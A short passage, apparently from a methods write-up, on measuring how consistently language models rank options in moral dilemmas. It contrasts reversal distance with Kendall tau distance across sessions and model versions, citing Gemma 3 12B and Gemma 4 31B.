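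A new version of a model can also rank things very differently from the old one. On the moral dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06. Each model's reversal distance would not reveal this, because it only compares that model's answers with the ranking nearest to them.

Stability therefore has to be measured separately, for example by the Kendall tau distance between the nearest rankings from two sessions. If two sessions give opposite rankings of five options, they disagree on all 10 pairs, even if the reversal distance is zero in both sessions. If several rankings are equally near, the experimenter should compare all of them, since a solver might return different ones for two identical sets of answers.
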